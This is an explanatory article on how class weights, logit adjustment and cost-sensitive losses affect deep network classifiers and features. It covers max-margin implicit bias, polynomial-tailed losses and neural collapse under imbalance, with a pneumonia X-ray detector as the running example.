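# How class weights and cost-sensitive losses affect what deep networks learn

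## Class weights, costs and the two places they can act

Class weighting multiplies the training loss on each example by a number that depends on the example's class, so mistakes on some classes count for more than mistakes on others. Developers use it when one class is rare in the data or when one kind of error does more harm than another. The technique is older than deep learning, and developers adopted it for neural networks with little change.

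Most of a neural network's layers turn an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers that summarize it, called the features or the representation. A final layer, the classifier, turns the features into one score per class. Class weights applied during training could alter the features, the classifier, or both. If they only move the classifier's boundary between classes, a developer can get the same result after training by moving a cut-off, and can move it again whenever priorities change. If they alter the features, a network trained without them may lack features that moving a cut-off cannot supply.

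### A pneumonia detector in two parts

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), for example, built *CheXNet*, a 121-layer network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability of pneumonia. They started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its last layer with one that had a single output. They then trained all the layers together on 98,637 X-rays.

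Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, write such a network as f(x) = W h(x) + b. Here x is the image and h(x) is its list of features. For a single class y, the formula reads

z_y = θ_y · h(x) + b_y

The score z_y is the logit of class y. The vector θ_y, one row of W, fixes which combination of features counts as evidence for the class; this is the classifier's direction for y. The number b_y is an offset that raises or lowers the score of y for every image alike. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

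p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a single output for that difference is enough, which is why CheXNet has only one.

In ordinary training, the loss on an example of class y is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to that class. The loss is near zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls to zero. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines empirical risk minimization as minimizing the plain average of the loss over the training set. This is the unweighted baseline for everything that follows.

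### Rare classes and unequal costs

If one X-ray in a hundred shows pneumonia, a detector that labels every image healthy is right 99 percent of the time but has no medical value. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, therefore measure performance by the balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates. The all-healthy detector has a balanced error of 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

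Rarity also matters when the training data differ from the patients seen in practice. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which weights each example by its likelihood in the target population divided by its likelihood in the training data (Byrd and Lipton, 2019, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*). If only the class proportions differ, the weight reduces to the class's share of the target population divided by its share of the training set. This simplification requires pneumonia to look the same on X-rays in the training data and the target population.

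The other reason for weighting is that some errors do more harm than others. A false alarm inconveniences a patient, while a missed case of pneumonia can kill. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hospital that considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and that would naturally penalize misses 99 times as heavily in training. Such a weight reflects a value judgement rather than class frequency, so it would make sense even if half of all patients had pneumonia.

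Developers often weight classes for both reasons. *MultiSense-Pneumo* (2026) describes a pneumonia screener for clinics with few resources. Its audio component weights pneumonia cases by the ratio of negative to positive examples, then adds a further 3-to-1 weight because those cases matter more.

### Multiplying the loss or adjusting the logits

Weighted cross-entropy puts a class weight w_y in front of the usual loss:

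L = −w_y log p_y

The most common choice is a weight inversely proportional to class size. With N examples in all and n_y in class y, the weight for class y is N / n_y. *Consistent Batch Normalization for Weighted Loss in Imbalanced-Data Environment* (2020) gives the example of a set with one minority example and 99 majority examples. The minority example gets a weight of 100 and each majority example gets about 1.01, so each class has a total weight of 100, and the minority example has 99 times the weight of a single majority example. Rajpurkar and colleagues used the same rule with a different scaling, setting the weight for pneumonia to the share of negative images in the training set. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) reports that this share was about 0.99.

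Inverse-frequency weights become extreme when a class is very small. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) uses a softer version, with a weight proportional to (1 − β) / (1 − β^n_y). Setting β to 0 gives no weighting, and letting it approach 1 gives inverse-frequency weighting. Other losses, such as focal loss, make the weight depend on the model's confidence in each example.

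Logit adjustment adds a constant to each logit and leaves the loss on each example without a multiplier. Menon and colleagues set out a version for use after training and a version for use during it. Let π_y be the share of class y in the training data and τ a tuning constant, equal to 1 in the basic case. After training, the developer picks the class with the highest value of

z_y − τ log π_y

A class that makes up 1 percent of the data gains about 4.6 points this way, and a class that makes up 99 percent gains about 0.01. In the training version, the constant enters the loss with the opposite sign:

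L = −log [ exp(z_y + τ log π_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k + τ log π_k) ]

The rare class's logit is now at a 4.6-point disadvantage throughout training, so the network has to learn correspondingly higher raw logits to fit the rare examples. The developer removes the adjustment at prediction time, but the network still produces the higher logits. With τ = 1, this loss is the balanced softmax, which *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2020) writes with class counts as n_y exp(z_y) / Σ_k n_k exp(z_k). *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) treats the two names as referring to the same loss.

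### What weights do to an ideal model

Many X-rays are ambiguous, because the shadow that pneumonia casts can resemble other conditions. For a given image, let q_y be the true probability of class y, meaning the share of patients with such an image who belong to that class. Suppose the network is flexible enough, and has enough data and training, to output any probabilities it needs for every image. The expected weighted loss on the image is

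−Σ_y w_y q_y log p_y

Define r_y = w_y q_y / Σ_k w_k q_k. These numbers are positive and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The expected loss equals Σ_k w_k q_k, which the network cannot influence, times the cross-entropy between r and p. Cross-entropy against a fixed distribution has its only minimum where the two distributions agree. The best output is therefore

p_y = w_y q_y / Σ_k w_k q_k

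Autor and colleagues derive this as a special case of a result for general costs. Taking logarithms gives log p_y = log q_y + log w_y, minus a term that is the same for all classes and so does not affect the softmax. Weighting therefore only adds log w_y to each logit. Changing the offsets b_y can produce this entire shift, leaving every feature and direction the same. Dividing each output by its class weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1 recovers the true probabilities.

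With weights of 99 for pneumonia and 1 for its absence, the shift is log 99, or about 4.6. The table shows the calculation for five patients. Here, "logit" means the pneumonia logit minus the no-pneumonia logit.

| True probability of pneumonia | Logit without weights | Logit with weights | Output of the weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −2.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
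| 0.05 | −2.94 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4.60 | 0.99 |

A patient with a 1 percent chance of pneumonia gets a score of 0.5. The scores no longer match the patients' chances of having pneumonia, but the order of the patients is the same in every column.

The same decisions follow from an unweighted model with a different cut-off, or decision threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the rule that one should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a patient whose probability of pneumonia is q has an expected cost of (1 − q) C_FP, and not flagging the patient has an expected cost of q C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when q is at least

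C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With costs of 1 and 99, the threshold is 0.01. A weighted model with a threshold of 0.5 and an unweighted model with a threshold of 0.01 therefore flag the same patients, provided that both are ideal. Elkan also gives the reverse conversion, from a desired threshold t to a weight. If the learner uses a threshold of 0.5, the weight on negative examples should be t / (1 − t). For t = 0.01 that is 1/99, the same as the cost ratio.

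Inverse-frequency weighting makes a hidden assumption about how bad each kind of error is. If 1 percent of the training images show pneumonia, the rule weights those images 99 to 1 over the rest, however the hospital compares missed cases with false alarms. The resulting model flags every patient whose risk is above the average in the training data. That minimizes the balanced error, but it is right for the hospital only if a missed case is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm, or if the patients in practice differ from the training set in a way that makes up the difference.

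Elkan argued that rebalancing the training set has little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners of the time, and so recommended training on the original data and applying the costs afterwards. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so changing the class proportions alters only the estimated base rates. A deep network, by contrast, uses one set of features for all the classes and trains those features together with the classifier.

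Caplin and colleagues found that the scores of pneumonia networks shift with the class weights very nearly as the ideal formula implies. This is limited evidence about the networks' features, because a network with poor features can satisfy the formula as well as one with good features. The formula relates the scores to whatever information the network has extracted.

### How weights reach the features

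Training adjusts a network by following the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and stepping the opposite way. For an image of class y, the gradient with respect to the features is

∂L/∂h = w_y Σ_k (p_k − 1{k = y}) θ_k

where 1{k = y} is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The sum is the ordinary, unweighted gradient, and the class weight multiplies all of it. Backpropagation, the procedure that passes the gradient down to earlier layers, carries the factor along. At the same level of error, an X-ray with pneumonia in the 99-to-1 example pushes on every layer of the network 99 times as hard as a healthy one.

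In the ideal case these pushes cancel. Averaged over the labels that an ambiguous image might have, the gradient becomes

(Σ_k w_k q_k) × Σ_k (p_k − r_k) θ_k

which is zero once p equals r. After the offsets have taken up the shift of log w, nothing is left to move the features. Real training falls short of the ideal, and whenever p and r differ the weights help decide which differences the network works hardest to remove.

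The training data are one limit. If about 1 percent of the CheXNet training images were positive, the network had roughly a thousand pneumonia cases to learn from. Each image has a single label rather than the true probability q, and a large weight magnifies the influence of the images' accidental features as well as those typical of the disease.

Limited capacity can also make the weights matter. Byrd and Lipton give the example of a straight line fitted to points that lie along a curve. The line can't fit every point, and the weights influence where it misses. Similarly, in a network too small to compute every useful feature, heavy weights on pneumonia would favour features that help to recognize it over features that distinguish one healthy chest from another.

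Class weights can also affect a network by changing what it has learned by the time training stops. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) shows, in a simplified model where each example's features are free variables, that weights change how fast the features of minority classes develop relative to those of majority classes. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves the relative speeds unchanged. Rajpurkar and colleagues kept the version of their network with the lowest loss on held-out data, so the network they used could still reflect a difference in speed.

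Inverse-frequency weighting can greatly reduce accuracy in practice, although in theory, as Menon and colleagues note, it leads to the lowest possible balanced error when data are unlimited. Wang and colleagues tested it on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In these versions, a few classes had many training images and many classes had few. At an imbalance ratio of 50, meaning the largest class was 50 times the size of the smallest, the weights raised accuracy from 45.5 to 47.7 percent. At 100 they lowered it from 41.6 to 38.2 percent, and at 200 from 36.8 to 25.3 percent. A likely contributor, according to Ren and colleagues, is that very large weights produce abnormally large gradients, which make training unstable. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the damage was in the features or in the final layer.

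### Offsets, directions and features

The network represents each X-ray as a point in feature space, and a flat boundary separates the points it calls pneumonia from the points it calls healthy. Weighting can change three things about this arrangement.

Changing the offsets b_y shifts the boundary without changing its direction, so the detector flags more or fewer patients but ranks them in the same order. The ideal calculation requires only this change.

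Changing the directions of the vectors θ_y tilts the boundary, so the same features count in different proportions and some patients may move past others in the ranking. Both this kind of change and a change of offset can occur even in a model that learns no features. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) compares weighted and unweighted logistic regression, in effect a classifier with fixed features, and reports different offsets and different decision boundaries. Imbalance also affects the lengths of the vectors θ_y, in ways that depend on the training algorithm. When Menon and colleagues trained the same network on long-tailed images, the frequent classes got longer vectors with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but this relation vanished or reversed with the Adam algorithm.

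A change in the features h(x) moves the points, so cases that no flat boundary could separate may become separable, or the reverse. Offsets and directions both belong to the final layer, so a developer can refit them later with the rest of the network frozen. Information missing from the features is much harder to restore. Features can also change numerically without changing the information they hold. For example, if training rotates all the points and rotates the directions to match, every prediction stays the same.

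Menon and colleagues give another reason why applying costs during training might produce a different network. If the loss has a single minimum, adjusting the logits inside the loss should lead to the same solution as adjusting them after training. But a deep network's loss has many local minima, and adding a constant to the logits during training is likely to lead to a different one.

Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit every training example, and developers often train them to interpolation, where they fit the training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton observe that such a network need not get one training example wrong to get another right, so the trade-off that makes weights matter in a small model may never arise. Any lasting effect of the weights must then come from how training selects one of the many solutions that fit the data,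 which is still poorly understood.

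## Why class weights can drop out of a fully trained model

Training data are separable for a linear classifier on fixed features if some flat boundary puts every example on the correct side. The features reaching the final layer of any network that fits all its training examples are separable, because that layer separates them. In theory, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear classifier on fixed, separable features toward the same boundary whatever the class weights are. In the limit, even the change of offset that the weights produce in an ideal model disappears.

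### The maximum-margin limit

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the basic result. Take two classes, with y = +1 for pneumonia and y = −1 for its absence, and a single logit θ · h(x). The offset b fits into this form as the coefficient of an extra feature that always equals 1. Define the signed logit of training example i as

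m_i = y_i θ · h(x_i)

The signed logit m_i is positive when the model classifies example i correctly. Dividing m_i by the length of θ gives the example's distance from the boundary. The cross-entropy on the example is log(1 + e^(−m_i)), which is close to e^(−m_i) when m_i is large.

Once θ separates the classes, doubling θ doubles every signed logit and lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite θ, and gradient descent makes θ longer for as long as training runs. Lengthening θ alone doesn't move the boundary, because only the direction of θ affects which class the model picks.

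The exponential in the loss determines that direction. If one example has a signed logit of 10 and another has 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient. As the logits grow, each step comes to depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary, called the support vectors. The direction of θ settles where these examples are as far from the boundary as possible. This is the maximum-margin classifier, the solution of

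minimize ‖θ‖² subject to m_i ≥ 1 for every i

The limit is the same for every starting point and for every step size small enough for training to converge. Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for softmax cross-entropy with many classes.

Training approaches this limit very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction has typically shrunk only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, its training error fell from 4 percent to zero and its validation error from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because growing logits made the remaining mistakes more confident. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest validation loss,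 as Rajpurkar and colleagues did with CheXNet, will therefore tend to stop long before the limit.

### Copying an example does not move the boundary

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue that the weights drop out because weighting an example is like duplicating it. A weight of 99 on an X-ray has the same effect on the total loss as 99 identical copies of that X-ray, which all sit at the same point in feature space. The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the nearest points are, not on how many examples share each point, so the weight doesn't move it.

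Suppose the network computes a single feature, with values of 1 and 2 for two healthy chests and 6 for one chest with pneumonia. The maximum-margin boundary is at 4, halfway between the nearest members of the two classes. The boundary stays at 4 with 99 copies of the pneumonia case. The argument extends to fractional weights, because multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change which classifier is best.

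The algebra of the exponential leads to the same conclusion. For a large signed logit m, the weighted loss is approximately

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 99 has the same effect as lowering the signed logit of each pneumonia case by log 99, or about 4.6, which training must then offset. This shift is large in the ideal model, where the logits are finite, but on separable data the logits grow without limit, so the shift eventually becomes negligible relative to them.

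The effect of class weights can take a very long time to disappear. In Soudry and colleagues' analysis, the signed logits of the support vectors grow like log t, apart from constants that depend on the data and the step size. After a million steps, log t is only about 14, so an extra 4.6 on the pneumonia cases would still be a third as large. The effect vanishes completely only in the limit, so some of it can remain at the end of a long training run.

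### What weights do before the limit

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the limit is the same for any positive weights within fixed bounds, and worked out how the weights affect the approach to it. For a linear classifier on separable data, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most of the order of

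(log n + D_KL(p* ‖ w) + M) / (γ* log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ* is the maximum margin, M is the bound on the weights, and w is the list of weights, scaled to sum to 1. The list p* gives each example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary, and examples that are not support vectors have a share of zero. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two lists differ. Concentrating weight on the hard examples near the boundary can therefore speed up training. Class weights do this only crudely, because they give an obvious case of pneumonia the same weight as a borderline one.

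The result changes if the data are not separable. Gradient descent then converges to finite values for the part of the classifier that deals with the inseparable examples, and the class weights help determine those values. In Xu and colleagues' two-class illustration, the boundary moves as the class weights change. The ideal model of the previous section involves an extreme case of inseparable data, because the same image can occur with either label.

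Xu and colleagues studied nonlinear networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, have this property if they have no offsets. The loss includes a small penalty on the size of the parameters. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the best solution, measured relative to the size of the parameters, approaches the largest margin the architecture allows, whatever the class weights are.

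This result is limited in two ways. It describes the minimum of the penalized loss, which gradient descent on a deep network may not reach. It also concerns only the size of the margin. A nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions, as Soudry and colleagues point out, so two sets of class weights could lead to equally large margins with different features.

Xu and colleagues also derived a bound on test error that depends on the class weights through the margin the network has reached when training stops. When they trained a network with five hidden units on two crescent-shaped clusters, the class weights affected both how fast the margin grew and the test error during training. Early stopping and strong penalties on parameter size preserve the influence of the class weights, because both keep the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units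 during training, does not stop this growth. Class weights also leave the end point of training unchanged in the simplified model of *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*.

### Weights that change during training

Some training methods adjust the weights as they go, for instance by raising the weight of whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to these methods. (ERM is empirical risk minimization, or unweighted training.)

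Their argument is simplest for a linear model with the squared loss, half the squared difference between the output and the label. Let q_i(t) be the weight on example i at step t, η the step size and h_i the features of example i. The gradient step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σ_i q_i(t) (θ(t) · h_i − y_i) h_i

Every training step adds some multiple of each example's feature vector to θ. Class weights change only the multiples, so the total change in θ is still a linear combination of the training examples' feature vectors.

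Suppose that no example's feature vector is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many features as examples. Then exactly one linear combination of the feature vectors takes the model from its starting point to a perfect fit. Any weighting scheme that drives the training loss to zero must end at that same solution, though it may take a different route. Zhai and colleagues also proved that the loss reaches zero if the example weights settle to positive constants and the steps are small enough. With cross-entropy, the corresponding end point for a linear model is the maximum-margin direction.

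Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the squared-loss result on six images of handwritten digits from MNIST, five showing a 0 and one showing a 1. Their linear model had one parameter for each of the 784 pixels. They trained it without weights, with fixed importance weights, and with weights that changed with the group losses. In all three cases, the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same point.

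The extension to neural networks relies on extreme width. The wider a network's layers are, the less each parameter has to move for the network to fit the data. In a suitable limit, the output stays close to a linear approximation around the initial parameters:

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + (θ − θ_0) · ∇f_0(x)

In this formula, θ contains all the network's parameters, θ_0 their initial values, and f_0 is the initial network. The gradient ∇f_0(x) measures how sensitive the initial network's output is to each parameter. It acts as a fixed feature vector, so the argument for linear models applies again. Zhai and colleagues proved that, with the squared loss and weights that converge during training, the final predictions of the weighted and unweighted networks differ by at most a constant times the width to the power −1/4, so making the network 16 times as wide halves this bound.

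The proof fails for ordinary cross-entropy without regularization because the parameters grow without limit, and the linear approximation becomes inaccurate as they grow. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the distance between the parameters and their starting values, which keeps the parameters finite.

With a penalty, the weights can affect the end point, but only if the network fits the training data less closely. For the squared loss in the wide limit, if the penalized, weighted network reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unpenalized, unweighted network by at most the order of √ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this bound by a factor of 10. In the six-image demonstration, the three models still fit the training data and converged to the same parameters when the penalty had a strength of 0.1. At a strength of 10, the models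 differed and none fit the training data.

Zhai and colleagues proved a related result for penalized cross-entropy. They compared the weighted network with a maximum-margin linear approximation that does not depend on the loss weights. The two assign the same class to every test input that the approximation classifies with enough confidence, and the required confidence falls as the network fits the training data better.

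### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues dispute the idea that weights are useless in networks that fit their training data. They trace the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy, the rate at which the loss shrinks on examples that the model already gets right. They propose a loss with a polynomial tail:

ℓ(m) = 1 / (m − β + 1)^α for m ≥ β

Below the switching point β, the loss is another decreasing function, such as a scaled logistic loss. The constant α sets how quickly the tail falls.

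The difference shows in what a weight does to a large signed logit. Ignoring the constant β − 1, the weighted loss is

w / m^α = 1 / (m / w^(1/α))^α

The weight now divides the signed logit by a fixed factor, whereas under cross-entropy it subtracts a fixed amount. A factor matters as much for a logit of 1,000 as for a logit of 10. Wang and colleagues proved that on separable data the direction of θ converges to the unit vector that separates the classes and minimizes

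Σ_i w_i / m_i^α

The boundary in this limit lies farther from heavily weighted examples. In the one-feature example, with α = 1, it ends up at about 3.6 when all weights are equal and at about 2.2 when the pneumonia case has a weight of 99. Under cross-entropy, it ends up at 4 with either weighting.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the weight w that gives the lowest test error in a simplified problem. The data form two clusters with perpendicular centres, in a space with many more dimensions than training examples. One class has τ times as many training examples as the other, but the test data are balanced. The conventional weight for a minority example would be τ. For α = 1, they proved an upper bound on the test error for weights near τ³, which is about 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1. The exponent is 3 because the ratio between the two classes' total contributions to the gradient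 is of order τ / w^(1/3), which stays near 1 when w is τ³.

In the same problem, if the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8. The proof derives this bound from errors on the minority class alone. That class makes up half the test data, so the classifier mislabels at least a quarter of the minority examples. Wang and colleagues show that under some conditions, the test error of a classifier trained with the polynomial loss tends to zero as the problem grows, while the maximum-margin classifier's error remains at least 1/8.

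Their experiments used deep networks, which the theorems do not cover. One task was to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The other was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The training photographs fell into four groups by hair colour and gender, and the smallest group had only 33 faces. Both test sets were balanced. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs. Training continued past a perfect fit except in the rows for early stopping. The "increased" weights are the standard ones raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces.

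| Loss and weights | Cats and dogs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Cross-entropy, standard weights | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Cross-entropy, increased weights | 57.4% | 78.7% |
| Polynomial tail, no weights | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| Polynomial tail, standard weights | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Polynomial tail, increased weights | 63.0% | 82.7% |
| Cross-entropy, standard weights, early stopping | 62.5% | 84.9% |
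| Polynomial tail, increased weights, early stopping | 63.5% | 85.9% |

Weights raised accuracy with the polynomial-tailed loss but not with cross-entropy, as the linear theory suggests. With cross-entropy, accuracy dropped on cats and dogs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to large variation between runs. Early stopping was at least as useful as changing the loss. Weighted cross-entropy with early stopping nearly matched the best fully trained network on the animals and beat it on the faces. We cannot tell from accuracy whether the polynomial-tailed loss changed the networks' features or only their final layers.

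Discarding data from the larger groups until all four were the same size also worked well on CelebA. Average accuracy was 82.3 percent, about the same as for a more carefully tuned polynomial loss. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for the polynomial loss, though it varied widely between runs. Unlike copying examples, discarding them can move the maximum-margin boundary, because it can remove support vectors.

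### Multiplying logits instead of adding to them

On separable data, logit adjustment during training fades for the same reason as a class weight. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, showed that multiplying the logits by class-dependent factors has a lasting effect. Their vector-scaling loss combines all three adjustments. For two classes it is

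L = w_y log(1 + e^(ι_y) e^(−Δ_y m))

where w_y is the class weight, ι_y an additive constant and Δ_y a multiplicative factor. When m is large, the loss is close to w_y e^(ι_y) e^(−Δ_y m). The weight and the additive constant each shift m by a fixed amount, but the factor rescales it.

Kini and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier on separable data, w_y and ι_y do not affect the limiting direction. The factors produce a cost-sensitive version of the maximum-margin classifier, in which the margins of the two classes have a chosen ratio. The class with the smaller factor gets the larger margin because its logits must grow further to reach the same loss. If pneumonia has a factor of 1/2 and its absence a factor of 1, the margin for pneumonia is twice the margin for its absence, and the boundary in the one-feature example moves from 4 to about 3.3.

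The same factor is a disadvantage at the start of training. When all the logits are zero, the gradient on an example is proportional to w_y Δ_y, so a factor of 1/2 on pneumonia halves the gradient from the pneumonia cases, exactly as halving their weight would. An additive constant can make up for this. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a network with multiplicative factors alone reached about 93 percent training accuracy after 200 passes through the data, while a network that also had additive constants reached about 97 percent. After 300 passes, the two networks had nearly the same balanced test accuracy, which is consistent with the multiplicative factors dominating late in training.

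Experiments comparing the two kinds of adjustment in deep networks only partly match the linear theory. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, Kini and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 71.9 percent for plain cross-entropy, 72.6 percent with class weights, 79.6 percent with multiplicative factors and 80.8 percent with additive constants. The additive version also beat the multiplicative one on their three other imbalanced datasets. Its advantage can't be explained by the linear limit, where additive constants have no effect. One possible explanation is that the networks were still far from that limit. Kini and colleagues also tuned each method on the same balanced data they used to measure accuracy, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

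Their results on Waterbirds are closer to the theory. In this dataset the background, water or land, usually matches the type of bird, and the rare groups are the birds on the wrong background. After 300 passes through the training data, worst-group accuracy was 68.1 percent with plain cross-entropy, 70.1 percent with additive constants and 75.4 percent with multiplicative factors. But when Wang and colleagues tested the same methods on their cats and dogs data, with networks that fit the training data perfectly, additive constants reached 66.9 percent and multiplicative factors 60.2 percent. The combined loss reached 69.3 percent after an extensive search for settings, and 58.6 percent with settings near those Kini and colleagues recommended.

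### Fixed features and learned features

In a linear model the features h(x) never change, so theorems about linear models describe only the classifier. Soudry and colleagues note that their result applies to the last layer of a deep network if its input features stop changing and are separable. The effect of class weights on the last layer would then fade with further training. But if the class weights influenced the features before the features stopped changing, that influence could remain.

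The theorems about very wide networks have the same limitation, though less obviously. These networks have hidden layers, but their effective features are the gradients ∇f_0(x), which the random initial parameters fix before training begins. Weighted and unweighted training agree there partly because neither learns new features. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results from this regime, often called lazy training, may not apply to ordinary networks.

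The training algorithm and the size of the model also matter. In one of Soudry and colleagues' examples, the Adam algorithm separated the data but did not approach the maximum-margin direction, even after two million passes. Zhai and colleagues' argument requires each update to be a combination of the training examples' features, but Adam's updates need not be, because it scales the step for each parameter separately. The theory also doesn't cover models with too few parameters to separate their data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this case for developers who retrain only a network's last layer, because that layer may have fewer parameters than there are examples to retrain it on.

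A more recent result covers networks in which training adjusts the hidden units as well as the output. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Zhu Wang, 2026) studies networks that choose treatments for patients, with a training loss that gives more weight to patients who did well. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. As the width and the training time both go to infinity, the predictions approach a function that separates the data and has the smallest possible variation norm. This norm is the total strength of the output connections after each hidden unit has been scaled to a standard size.

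The class weights do not appear in that limiting problem, so they can drop out even when a network learns its features. They may still affect the path training takes and, if several functions tie for the smallest norm, which one it reaches. The result assumes that the predictions converge, apart from their overall scale, and it does not extend to networks with more than one hidden layer.

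## How weights change the arrangement of features and the order in which they are learned

Theories with fixed features can't show whether class weights change those features. The simplest theory in which features can change is the unconstrained features model, which leaves out the layers that compute them. It treats the feature vector h_i of each training example as free variables and trains them together with the classifier vectors θ_1, …, θ_K, one for each of K classes. The justification is that an overparameterized network can place its training examples almost anywhere in feature space, so the loss determines where they end up. But the model doesn't include the inputs, so it can't represent similarities between them, such as two X-rays that look alike.

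### The symmetric arrangement

When networks train on balanced data long after they fit it perfectly, their final layers tend toward a regular pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered in 2020 and named neural collapse. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) describes its four parts. The features of each class shrink to their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths, and the angles between them are equal and as large as possible. Each classifier vector points toward the mean of its own class. The network then assigns a new example to the class with the nearest mean.

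For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(K − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes, about 109 degrees for four, whose means form a tetrahedron, and about 96 degrees for ten.

*The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) explains the shrinking for the squared loss. If one position in feature space is best for one example of a class, it is also best for every other example of that class, because nothing in the model distinguishes them. Fang and colleagues proved that the full symmetric pattern minimizes the cross-entropy when classes are balanced and the lengths of the vectors are limited, but they left open whether training reaches it or stalls at another stationary point. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps does reach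 it, for a special family of starting points and a number of classes that is a power of two.

### Imbalance without a limit on size

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, worked out what replaces the symmetric pattern when some classes have R times as many examples as the others. They studied unweighted cross-entropy with a penalty on the size of the variables. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the arrangement approaches the solution of

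minimize Σ_k ‖θ_k‖² + Σ_i ‖h_i‖² subject to (θ_y − θ_c) · h_i ≥ 1

for every example i, where y is its class and c is any other class. This is the maximum-margin problem of the previous section with the features set free.

At the solution, each example has a logit of 1 − 1/K for its own class and −1/K for every other class, whatever the size of its class. Imbalance therefore leaves the margins equal but changes the relative lengths of the feature and classifier vectors. The sum above includes one classifier vector per class but a feature vector for every example, so it is smallest when larger classes have longer classifier vectors and shorter feature vectors.

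When two of four classes are ten times as large as the other two, the formulas of Thrampoulidis and colleagues give the large classes classifier vectors 1.41 times as long as those of the small classes, but features only 0.66 times as long. The classifier vectors of the two small classes are 85 degrees apart, and those of the two large classes are 117 degrees apart. The pattern is reversed for the features, which are 130 degrees apart for the small classes and 101 degrees apart for the large ones.

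In this solution, the features of the rare classes remain well separated, and the crowding occurs in the classifier. A developer could freeze these features and fit a classifier that treats all four classes alike. With only two classes, as in a pneumonia detector, the solution is symmetric at any imbalance ratio, so the model predicts that imbalance does not affect the final arrangement.

Class weights do not affect the limit here either. Xu and colleagues' theorem about maximum margins allowed different weights to produce different features with equally large margins. This cannot happen in the unconstrained features model, where the solution is unique apart from rotations of the whole arrangement. No one has yet proved that gradient descent without a penalty always reaches this solution when classes are imbalanced.

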